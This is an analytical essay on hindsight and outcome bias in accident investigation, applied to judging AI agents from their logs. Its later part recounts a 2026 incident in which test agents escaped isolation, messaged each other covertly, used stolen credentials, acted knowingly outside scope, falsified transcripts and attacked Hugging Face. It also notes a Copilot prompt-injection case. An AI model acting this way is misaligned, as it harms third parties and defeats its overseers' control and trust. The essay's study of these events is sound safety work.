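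The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that the human mind is very small compared with the problems it has to solve. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) applies this idea to work in places such as cockpits and operating theatres. People there use what they know to pursue their goals, but they take in only some of the data, recall only some of their knowledge, and often have conflicting goals. Looking for more evidence takes time and effort that they also need for other things.

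Reviewers who know the outcome tend to overlook these limits. According to Woods and Cook, they assume that someone who showed knowledge in one setting, such as an exam, would have recalled it in every other setting. They also assume that anyone who had the data must have been able to see what it meant, and that the goal that turned out to matter most was obviously the most important beforehand. For example, when an anaesthetist went ahead with an operation despite a hint of heart trouble, the reviewer sees only the hint and misses that the anaesthetist was also balancing the surgeon's schedule and the needs of other patients.

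These assumptions make people's behaviour look baffling, so a reviewer often attributes it to a lack of effort. The organisation then urges its staff to try harder and punishes those who fail, but leaves the conflict between goals unresolved for the next person.

The weakness of local rationality is that it is hard to refute. Dekker writes that what people do makes sense to them, because otherwise they would not do it. The principle then applies equally to a pilot who misread a confusing display and to one who skipped a check because he was bored. Dekker's test is whether similar people in the same situation would find the action sensible. If they would not, he suggests the cause may be sabotage or psychiatric disorder. But this leaves out ordinary carelessness, since someone who is neither a saboteur nor mentally ill can cut a corner that most of his colleagues would not.

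Woods and colleagues are more cautious. They use local rationality to find out how an error came about, and they accept that some actions are clearly erroneous. They also distinguish a bad outcome from a defect in the process, such as failing to consider relevant evidence, but admit that it is difficult to define a good process without looking at outcomes. This version is easier to defend because it explains why a decision seemed reasonable to the person who made it and leaves open whether it was sound. Like Dekker's version, it assumes that people are trying to do their jobs, an assumption that may not suit AI agents.

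### Why more data can make this worse

Even a fuller record may not show an investigator what the person saw, because a recorder usually stores what was available, not what the person noticed. Dekker, following Woods, distinguishes the availability of data from its observability. Data is available if it was physically present somewhere, and observable if someone with the same tasks, goals and instruments could realistically have picked it up.

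As technology improves, available data grows much faster than people's capacity to attend to it. Suppose an operator can take in 50 items an hour. If her equipment records 100 an hour, an investigator can list 50 that she missed in that time. If it records 5,000, the investigator can list 4,950. The second list will look much worse in a report, even though the operator did nothing differently.

More material also makes cherry-picking easier. Suppose that one remark in 50 could pass as a sign of haste, whether or not the speakers were in a hurry. An investigator with 100 remarks will find about two. With 5,000, she will find about 100, which is enough for a long and persuasive chapter on haste. She could probably write an equally persuasive chapter on fatigue or overconfidence. To show that a crew was unusually hurried, she would need to know how often such remarks occur on ordinary flights.

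An accurate record can still leave out what matters most. *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* describes a private jet that pitched violently up and down during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. A video filmed by one of them showed that the pilots had not responded to a warning light for the jet's pitch control system and had not switched on the seatbelt sign, and prosecutors charged the pilots.

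Anyone who watched the video would have seen two men ignoring a warning light. They did ignore it, but the video did not show that the jet had been flying with this fault for a long time. The light had become a normal part of the cockpit, and the pilots treated it as a false alarm. The cockpit also had no checklist telling pilots what to do when the light came on, and the video did not show that either.

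### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

In 1941, American officials had many signs that Japan was preparing to attack. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* explains the surprise by distinguishing signals from noise. A signal is a sign that points to the danger that came, and noise is everything that points elsewhere. The signals were scattered among several government agencies, and nobody at the centre had put them together. Some got lost among signs that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others down, and secrecy kept others from people who could have used them.

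The noise included signs of a real threat. Japan did advance southward, invading Malaya and the Philippines at almost the same time as it attacked Pearl Harbor. When officials concentrated on the signs of that advance before the attack, nothing marked which signs were noise.

A historian can lay all the pieces side by side, but no one in 1941 had the complete record. In that sense, the investigation creates it. Similarly, when a company stores the messages of several teams and agents together, a reviewer who reads them in order may forget that no single person received them all.

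The foreword to Wohlstetter's book blames narrow expectations, or "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely", and warns against assuming that the watchers merely lacked skill. The criticism of narrow expectations would hold up in a fair review, because it concerns what officials were prepared to look for before the attack. Blaming them for failing to recognise one particular message is much harder to justify.

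### One warning in 20,000

A reviewer who reads only the warning that came before the harm can miss how many other warnings were not followed by harm. Suppose the engineer who supervises the storage agent also supervises many other agents, and monitoring software sends her 1,000 warnings a day. If one warning in 20,000 precedes real harm, harm follows a warning about once every 20 days.

If she spent two minutes on each warning, a day's 1,000 warnings would take her just over 33 hours. In an eight-hour day with no breaks and no other work, she could read 240. If she picked them at random, she would have a 24% chance of opening the one that mattered, and she would still have to recognise it.

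A reviewer starts from the lost customer records and works back to the warning that came before the loss. The warning shows that an agent is about to delete a folder named "cust_old_2", which the software has marked "possible customer data". The reviewer can spend all afternoon on this one warning, and it looks unmistakable.

Whether the supervisor should have caught it depends on the 19,999 harmless warnings, which the reviewer has probably not read. If half of them carry the same mark, the supervisor would have had to read about 500 marked warnings a day, which would take nearly 17 hours. If only 1% carry it, she would have had about ten a day to read, which would take 20 minutes.

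In the second case, only about one marked warning in 200 precedes harm, so the supervisor would still have had good reason to expect any particular one to be harmless. But 20 minutes a day is little time when a company could lose the only copy of its customer records, and the reviewer could fairly ask why the supervisor did not spend it. The warning about "cust_old_2" is word for word the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to count the other warnings to tell which case she is dealing with.

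### Evidence from X-rays, animations and slow motion

Dekker's argument is mostly about what investigators do with records. He did not test whether richer records make judgements worse, but other researchers have come closer to doing so.

Muhm, Miller and colleagues (1983), in *Lung Cancer Detected During a Screening Program Using Four-Month Chest Radiographs*, studied men at high risk of lung cancer who had a chest X-ray every four months. When doctors found a tumour, the researchers re-examined that patient's earlier X-rays. Once they knew where to look, they could see about 90% of the tumours in the outer parts of the lungs on earlier images. The radiologists who first read those images had to search both lungs of every patient, most of whom did not have cancer.

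Some radiologists who missed tumours may have been careless, since "visible in retrospect" covers everything from a faint smudge to an obvious mass. In a Japanese series of 64 patients with tumours that showed on X-rays, doctors had failed to diagnose 17 when they first appeared. Eleven of these were ambiguous and detectable only in retrospect, but doctors might have caught the other six at the time. In other cases in the series, doctors saw the shadow but took it for an inflammation, usually tuberculosis, a disease they knew well.

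The X-ray evidence shows that people can find more in a record once they know the outcome, but not that one kind of record produces more bias than another. *The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) tested whether the computer animations that lawyers show in court increase hindsight bias. Participants judged the likelihood of road accidents that they had either watched as animations or read about in text with diagrams. Hindsight bias was larger for those who watched the animations.

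Hindsight bias also reversed in the experiment when the animation stopped just before the collision. People who had not been told the outcome thought a crash was more likely than people who knew it had happened. The researchers called this the propensity effect and attributed it to the strong sense that moving vehicles are heading for a particular result. A vivid record can therefore make a crash seem inevitable even to someone who does not know the ending, so hiding the last few seconds may not remove the bias.

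Slowing a recording down can make the actions in it seem more intentional. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, showed participants either surveillance footage of a real murder or replays of violent contact in professional American football. In four experiments with 1,610 people, those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the action was intentional, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. Four further experiments, with 2,737 people, found that showing the footage at both speeds reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

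The footage alone cannot show what the killer intended, so the researchers could not tell whose judgement of intent was correct. But the impression of extra time was false. A reviewer who spends an hour on a decision that took four seconds may get a similar impression, as the investigators at Cali could have from the exchange about the runway. This is an inference from the video experiments, which did not involve written records.

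### When the record protects people

Investigators would not do better with less complete records. In 1994 a British military Chinook helicopter flew into a hillside in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board, including its pilots. It carried no flight recorder. Senior officers found the two pilots guilty of gross negligence, and Dekker complains that nobody seriously investigated reports of computerised helicopters whose controls had moved without a command. Recorded data might have shown whether that had happened on this flight. Without it, the accusers were largely guessing, and the pilots could not answer them. The British government withdrew the finding in 2011.

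Records also guard against the effect of hindsight on memory, which Woods and colleagues suggest may be related to the way leading questions can alter what eyewitnesses remember. Both problems can affect an interview after an accident, since the investigator and the witness know what happened, but neither can affect a message written an hour before the accident.

A record can also settle an accusation. Suppose a manager claims that the supervisor ignored the warning about "cust_old_2" and let the deletion go ahead. If the log shows that the warning reached her four minutes after the agent deleted the folder, the claim is false, and reviewers can see this without imagining her state of mind. Without the Cali recording, somebody might have suspected the captain of forcing the new runway on a reluctant first officer, but the recording shows that he asked and the first officer agreed.

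Dekker's own steps for reconstructing how events looked to a crew begin with a detailed record. He also quotes Scott Snook, who studied how American fighter jets came to shoot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook approached the data angry at the air controllers who had watched without acting, but each time he finished, he "came out sympathetic and unnerved". This is one researcher's account of his own reactions, but it suggests that a large amount of data need not lead to blame when the investigator uses it to understand how people normally worked.

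In 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal, number 109, at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit an express head-on. Investigators blamed the driver, and newspapers printed a photograph of a different driver reading a paper at the controls. It then emerged that many drivers had passed signal 109 at red over the preceding years, and that their union had complained about how hard it was to see. Driver error soon lost credibility as an explanation. An investigator who collected only the data from the day of the crash would not have found this evidence.

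## When is it fair to judge a decision by its outcome?

In the roulette and card experiments, the judges knew everything the decision maker knew, so they had nothing to learn from the outcome. Reviewers of real accidents usually know less than the people they are judging, so a bad outcome can be evidence about the decision, and ignoring it would also be a mistake.

Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who has only the outcome to go on can reasonably start by assuming that a disaster, such as the loss of a space shuttle, came from a bad decision. Governments usually set up commissions of inquiry only for policies that failed.

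Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued that studies of how people judge decisions by their results had not shown that doing so is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a pipe may have burst. Similarly, bad decisions tend to end badly, but it does not follow that a decision that ended badly was probably a bad one.

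Lipshitz is right that this does not follow automatically. Whether it is true in a particular case depends on how common unsound decisions are and how often sound and unsound decisions each lead to harm.

### Working it out with Bayes' rule

Suppose that 20% of decisions of some kind are unsound, and that harm follows 30% of the unsound ones and 5% of the sound ones. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 decisions, 200 are unsound, and 60 of those end in harm. The other 800 are sound, and 40 of those end in harm. A reviewer who knows only that harm occurred should therefore put the chance that the decision was unsound at 60 in 100. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

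P(unsound | harm) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%

Changing the figures changes the answer a great deal:

| Unsound decisions per 1,000 | Harm follows unsound / sound decisions | Harms after unsound decisions | Harms after sound decisions | Chance that a harmful decision was unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% / 5% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 200 | 6% / 5% | 12 | 40 | 23% |
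| 20 | 30% / 5% | 6 | 49 | 11% |

In the first row, harm is strong evidence of an unsound decision because it follows unsound decisions six times as often as sound ones. In the second, harm follows unsound decisions only slightly more often than sound ones, as might happen with a disease that kills most patients whatever their doctors do. In the third, unsound decisions are as dangerous as in the first, but they are so rare that nearly nine-tenths of the harm follows sound decisions. A reviewer who concludes that a harmful decision was probably unsound would be right only in the first row.

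Success is weaker evidence than harm. In the first row, 140 of the 200 unsound decisions end without harm, and a good outcome lowers the chance that a decision was unsound only from 20% to about 16%.

People do not necessarily give harm this weight. Peecher and Piercey found that people judged auditors too harshly in some cases and too leniently in others. They had predicted both from prospect theory, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. According to *Judging Auditor Negligence*, the harshness appeared when the correct probability of negligence was below 40%. If this holds outside auditing, reviewers will tend to be too hard on the decision maker in the second and third rows, and perhaps too easy on him in the first.

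### Can hindsight bias be rational?

The philosopher Brian Hedden also defends hindsight bias in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*. He argues that people who learn that an event happened are often right to conclude that the earlier evidence pointed to it more strongly than they had thought. He gives two reasons.

One reason to consider the outcome is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence that people had at the time. A therapist may have spent many hours with a patient, while a juror has only a summary. If the patient later attacks someone, the juror should think it more likely that the therapist saw something alarming that the summary leaves out, because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it.

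Hedden's second reason applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, since she may be unsure what it supports. In his example, someone has raw statistics on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember how to write one step of the calculation. She thinks two versions are equally likely to be right, one giving an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer and the other 0.1%. If she then hears that an exposed person got the cancer, her confidence in the first version should rise from 50% to 99.9% by Bayes' rule.

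This only partly defends the people in the experiments. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students guessed the answers of others who had read the same passage, so they had no reason to think those others had extra evidence. Hedden's second reason could still apply, since few students know what 150 words about the Gurkhas imply about a war. But it justifies raising their estimates by some unknown amount, and Hedden accepts that people may raise them too much, or only to protect their self-esteem.

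Neither reason applies to the roulette gambles, because the students knew the chance of winning. Hedden's argument is a much better defense of hindsight bias than of outcome bias.

The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* applies similar reasoning to people's memories of their own opinions. Someone who is unsure what she thought beforehand, and who trusts her own judgement, should take the event as a sign that she had half expected it. The probability she gave at the time is fixed, as a commenter on the post objected, but she may not remember it, and then the event is some evidence of what it was. If she wrote the probability down, she should look it up instead of inferring it from the event.

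### Hindsight as a by-product of learning

Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight Bias: A By-Product of Knowledge Updating?*, proposed a model of how people reconstruct a forgotten opinion. In their model, learning the outcome changes what people believe about the underlying facts. When they cannot recall their earlier answer, they work it out again from these updated beliefs, using a simple rule that chooses between options based on the best clue that distinguishes them.

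Suppose the storage agent's supervisor had been unsure whether "cust" in the folder name "cust_old_2" meant "customer" or "custom". After the loss, she knows it meant "customer". If someone then asks what she had thought of the folder, she reasons from that knowledge and concludes that she must have been worried about it.

In two studies, Hoffrage and colleagues found that people's knowledge shifted towards the feedback they received. Their model accounted for 75% of the cases in which hindsight bias or its reverse occurred. Helping people recall what they had known before the feedback reduced the bias.

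On this account, hindsight bias comes from a useful habit. The supervisor ought to remember what "cust" means. But the same habit can mislead a reviewer who is asking what the supervisor knew before the loss. Baron and Hershey point out that drawing cards from a deck of unknown mix teaches a player something about the deck, but that this can only help her with later draws. Similarly, the company can reasonably stop trusting "unused" labels after the loss and still find that the deletion was sound given what anyone could have known that night.

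### What a complete log changes

Economists have studied when an employer should pay for results. Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) gives the example of a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the employer can see only how long the machine runs, it makes sense to base part of the repairman's pay on that, even though he will sometimes lose money through bad luck. If she could watch him work, she could pay him for the agreed effort and penalise anything less. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the general principle that a signal has value only if it affects the likelihood ratio, which in this example compares how probable a given running time is after good work and after poor work.

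These results suggest a rule for reviewing logs, though none of these researchers tested it. If a log shows everything that bears on the quality of a decision, and the reviewer can tell what it supports, the outcome should not affect her verdict. The more doubt the log leaves, the more the outcome should count. Suppose the log lowers the chance that a decision was unsound from 20% to 2%. If harm is still six times as likely after an unsound decision, learning that harm occurred raises the chance to 11%, as in the third row of the table, rather than to the 60% it would reach without the log.

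The outcome matters more when the recorded reasons are missing or false. If the company did not keep the storage agent's chain of thought, the reviewer can see that it deleted the folder, but perhaps not whether it had noticed a sign of live data and gone ahead anyway. The reviewer has the same problem if the written reasoning misstates the agent's reasons. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Even then, a reviewer who can check which files the agent opened will probably learn more from that than from the loss.

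Giving people complete information does not make them follow this rule. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) had students play a game in which one player could spend money to improve another's chance of winning a prize. The second player saw exactly how much the first had spent, and could then pay to punish them. Second players punished bad luck as severely as a large drop in effort (1.4 standard deviations). When they had to choose the punishment before learning the result, their choices were twice as responsive to effort. People with no stake in the prize showed the same bias.

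Rewarding luck can also encourage bad decisions. In *Good decision vs. good results*, investors who had requested a particular level of investment were more satisfied with someone who ignored the request and got lucky than with someone who followed it and lost money. A company that judged AI agents this way would favour agents that exceeded their instructions as long as the results were good.

In a model by the economist Moritz Loewenfeld, outcome bias leads employers to reward the worse of two choices. Suppose option A pays $1 for each spot on a die. Option B pays $1 more than A on every roll from one to five, and nothing on a six. B beats A on five rolls out of six, but A is the better choice because the two pay the same six amounts, except that B has a $0 where A has a $1. Someone who expects a bonus whenever his choice beats the alternative should still pick B.

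### Paying for harm without finding fault

The law of many nations, as Roese and Vohs note, requires courts to judge defendants by what they could have foreseen. Strict liability is an exception, under which whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Many legal systems apply it to dangerous activities such as blasting.

Under strict liability, the city in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge case would know in advance that it must pay $1,000,000 for any flood the bridge caused, and would use its own estimate of the risk. If it put the chance of a preventable flood at 15% a year, it would expect to lose $150,000 and would hire the $100,000 operator. If it put the chance at 5%, it would expect to lose only $50,000, so it would not hire the operator and would pay for the damage if a flood happened. A court could hold the city liable without estimating the earlier risk or finding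 the city careless.

Strict liability works only if the defendant can afford to pay, since a company that would go bankrupt after a disaster has less reason to prevent one. It also suits cities and companies better than employees. Holmstrom's repairman, for example, dislikes risk, so making him bear more of it for the sake of incentives has a drawback. Most importantly, strict liability is a rule about who pays, and being held liable under it is no reason to think worse of the decision.

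Criminal law sometimes takes outcomes into account too. Brownback and Kuhn cite Oregon, where the minimum sentence is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder, although an attempt can fail by luck. Baron and Hershey suggest that punishing worse consequences more severely might set a clearer precedent, even when the judge knows what the offender knew. They compare this to the utilitarian argument for punishing the innocent, which shows how unjust such punishment may be.

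### Does explaining an action excuse it?

Critics say that no-blame investigation excuses negligence. This objection is most convincing when someone breaks a rule that is well known and easy to follow. Suppose a surgeon does not wash his hands between patients. An investigator who asks why this made sense to him may learn that washing was a nuisance and nobody checked. The hospital can then start checking, but this explanation does not excuse the surgeon, because he knew the risk to his patients and could easily have avoided it.

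To decide whether to excuse an action, an investigator has to explain it and then compare it with a standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. The explanation may help the person, as when a pilot's chart was misleading, or count against him, as when the pilot wrote that he knew of the danger and did not care.

No-blame investigation also has a practical defence. People who expect punishment report fewer of their mistakes, which leaves their organisation with less to learn from. This may be a good reason not to punish negligent people, but it isn't a reason to deny that they were negligent.

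Blaming managers instead of workers does not avoid the problem of hindsight. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and blows up his machine. Some "reputedly enlightened people" instead blame the managers and designers, who protest that they did not know what the consequences would be. When someone in the crowd reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, they have no answer. If the operator should be judged on what he knew at the time, so should the designer who approved a confusing screen years earlier.

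### Should reviewers presume that an AI agent acted in good faith?

Local rationality assumes that people are trying to do their jobs. This is usually safe to assume about a pilot, who would probably die in a crash. An AI agent does not suffer the harm it causes, and its training may have given it aims that its developers did not intend. Some agents have written in their logs that an action was outside their permitted scope and then taken it.

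Reconstructing the agent's situation can still be useful. A reviewer can use the storage agent's log to establish what instructions it had and what its tools returned before it deleted the folder. But she should treat its good faith as only one possibility. The agent may have been trying to tidy the storage and misjudged the label, or it may have been trying to free as much space as possible, whatever the folders held, and written down reasons that a reader would accept.

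The loss of the records does not help her choose between these explanations, since deleting that folder would have destroyed the records either way. By Bayes' rule, harm is evidence of bad aims only if it is more likely when the aims are bad. The agent's other decisions about deleting folders would be better evidence, especially where company policy clearly forbade deleting a large folder. Leaving those folders alone would count in its favour, though less so if it could have expected someone to check, because an agent with bad aims might behave well whenever it expects a review.

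Presuming bad faith would be equally wrong, because a reviewer could then read any innocent sentence in the log as a cover story. Proof of the agent's good faith would not excuse the people who deployed it, either. If they knew its aims were in doubt and still let it delete folders without a backup, that was their own decision, and a reviewer should judge it by what they knew at the time.

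## What does an AI agent's log show about what was foreseeable?

A reviewer who judges the people who deployed an agent by what they knew at the time can learn only part of that from the agent's log. In the case of the deleted folder, she can ask whether the agent had already read anything suggesting that the folder held live records, whether the supervising engineer saw a warning, and whether the developer, the company that built the model, had seen it make the same mistake in earlier runs. The answers can differ, since the agent may have opened a file list full of customer names a minute before the deletion while the supervisor saw only a message that the clean-up was on schedule.

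After the loss, a reviewer can easily merge all this into a statement like "the warning signs were there", which could be true even if nobody who could have stopped the deletion had seen any of them.

### Which records answer which question?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need to explain what went wrong and divides causes into three groups. System factors come from how a company built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the job itself, such as an unclear request or a web page containing hidden malicious commands. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the job, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

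The cognitive errors are the most relevant to what the agent could foresee. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. If the storage agent never looked inside the folder, it failed to observe. If it looked and took "cust" to mean "custom", it misunderstood. If it wrote that the files were probably customer records and deleted them anyway, it made a bad decision. The log shows that the agent foresaw the harm only in this last case.

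Activity logs are the main evidence of what was foreseeable, because they should contain all of the model's inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought. Without them, the cause of even a well-known failure can remain unclear. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

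A reviewer needs more than the agent's log to find out what the supervisor knew. Ezell and colleagues tabulate 18 kinds of useful information, but none records which warnings reached a supervisor or whether she opened them. This gap is surprising because the aviation scheme they cite as an example includes a level for unsafe supervision. An activity log may show that a filter raised an alarm, but to learn who saw it, a reviewer would also need the alert system's delivery records and the messages engineers sent one another.

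Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep system documentation and a log of changes to each version. These records show what the developer did to the model, but a reviewer needs logs of earlier runs to find out what the developer had seen the model do. Companies do not keep those logs forever. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under such a policy, the developer keeps flagged runs longer than the ordinary runs a reviewer would want to compare them with.

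A reviewer must also know whose actions the log records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that investigators need the identity an agent used for each tool call to tell whether someone mismanaged the agent's access or the agent got around the controls. If ten agents share a password, a record of its use doesn't show which of them used it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All of these problems arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with its usual filters against hacking switched off to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

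Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, because nobody could use the weakness in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

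OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the logs during three visits totalling six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in the messages and in about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of a single agent. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR notes where anything important was removed.

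Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

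The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When one attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents reconstructed how events looked from the inside, as Dekker wants investigators to do, but they did not compare the action with any standard.

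The choice of transcripts could also have misled the investigators. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A later check found that these transcripts contained only about 30% of the messages about the attack. Such a search starts from the outcome, so it can easily miss agents that read the same messages and did something else.

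For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI selected them because the agent had used the main message board, regardless of what the agent did there. The investigators took 100 random messages and traced almost all of them to an agent in the set.

Even this set leaves out agents that never found the board, so it cannot show how an ordinary run went. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day as METR's, provides part of the comparison. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. These tasks were therefore a much better predictor of trouble than the test as a whole. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit as intended. If OpenAI had that estimate before July, it could have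 expected many agents to get stuck.

### What did the agents know?

The log shows that some agents knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. A reviewer can conclude, without knowing how the attack ended, that these agents understood the limits of their task.

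She cannot say how many of the 700 did. The investigators used AI to search 10 to 30 transcripts for such statements. They report that agents often made them but give no rate.

Knowing that an action is out of bounds is also different from foreseeing harm. One agent did both. It noticed that a key it had obtained could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was running, and it held back because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

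Elsewhere the investigators had to infer what the agents intended, and at least once they got it wrong. They took the term "PHASEONE", which appeared on the message board and in agents' reasoning, for a phase of one of the agents' large joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. Two agents used versions of the name because both were working on a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer.

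This mistake matters for foreseeability because a phase one implies a phase two, and so a plan made in advance. METR does not say why the investigators misread the word, and it could have confused anyone. But they could presumably see a plan in it more easily because they knew that hundreds of agents had gone on to attack a company together.

The transcript of the first PHASEONE agent, which started the main board, suggests something less organised than a planned attack. About seven hours after finding that it could create folders on the server, the agent concluded that its task was impossible and realised that other agents might help. Its first message asked for ideas. Nothing in METR's account suggests that it was thinking about attacking Hugging Face then. The next morning it noticed a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had credentials, and another agent found some a day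 later. The second PHASEONE agent did organise others, sending out hundreds of assignments. A reviewer who starts from those assignments and works backwards could easily read a plan into the first agent's request for help.

Even an accurate log can overstate what an agent knew at a particular step. When an agent's working environment was reset, its memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. A reviewer would be wrong to treat those messages as proof of what the agent knew after the reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, and METR found small tests of such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

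### What did people at OpenAI know?

OpenAI lists several earlier signs in its report. METR's review did not cover how OpenAI responded to them. The table separates what the agents did from what staff knew at the time, according to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other on the package server during training | The report mentions nobody who noticed |
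| About 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders found evidence of this on 5 July |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff linked the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in, took the server offline and replaced it |
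| 8 July | Started a new message board on the replacement | OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

When staff let the test continue on 27 June, the responders do not seem to have known that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before. They knew that agents were scanning the network and using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The decision sounds reckless to anyone who reads the events in order, because they learn about the administrator access first.

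It was already known that agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, and that one of the few services they were allowed to use had become a way around the controls. A reviewer can criticise the decision to let the run continue without mentioning what happened in July. It would help to know why the on-call staff thought continuing was safe, but the report does not give their reasons.

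In its report, OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight is a reasonable explanation for missing the first notes in May, when one agent asked if anyone had a missing file. It is a weaker explanation for the end of June, because by then staff had identified the message board and its use as a stepping stone.

Press coverage made the signs look clearer than the report does. The report describes an earlier response, but The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, changes this to prevention. The article does quote the report's original sentence. It also states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet, as if the company were a single observer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats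 the company the same way.

According to OpenAI, an internal team saw the board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or what communication between agents could mean. That does not clear the company, since a reviewer can fairly ask why the information did not reach them. But she should ask the team that saw the board why it did not pass this on, and judge the leaders on the information they had.

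What staff did is evidence of what they knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. If OpenAI had suspected its agents, it probably would not have begun with that question.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to judge. Responders had withdrawn the shared password from new runs and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI could not have foreseen that flaw, but it had good reason to expect agents to attack the server again, since they had just done so and the test still contained impossible tasks.

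Foreseeability depends on how specifically a reviewer describes the harm. On 7 July, an attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents would have seemed extremely unlikely, but another escape through the package server would have seemed much more likely. People defending a decision will tend to describe the harm narrowly, and critics will tend to describe it broadly. The broad description is fairer here because responders were choosing precautions against escapes in general, and stronger precautions could have worked no matter which company the agents attacked afterwards.

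### How often did such signs lead nowhere?

OpenAI does not report how many similar warnings came to nothing, how many network scans set off alerts in the same months, or how many tests the on-call staff allowed to continue without trouble. The alert of 27 June raises the same problem as the warning about "cust_old_2", whose significance depended on thousands of harmless warnings. METR could not supply this information, because the agreed scope of its review did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

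The nearest thing to a comparison is OpenAI's later search through millions of past runs. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply, as did attempts to probe the system beyond permitted limits. Presumably most of these episodes led to no outside harm, so a single one would have been weak evidence of an attack to come. The rising trend would have been a better warning to anyone measuring it.

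OpenAI measured that trend after the attack, using a search it had improved with what it learned from the attack. The information was in its logs all along, but that does not show that anyone there knew it. Dekker's distinction between data that is available and data that someone could realistically have noticed applies here to a company instead of a cockpit.

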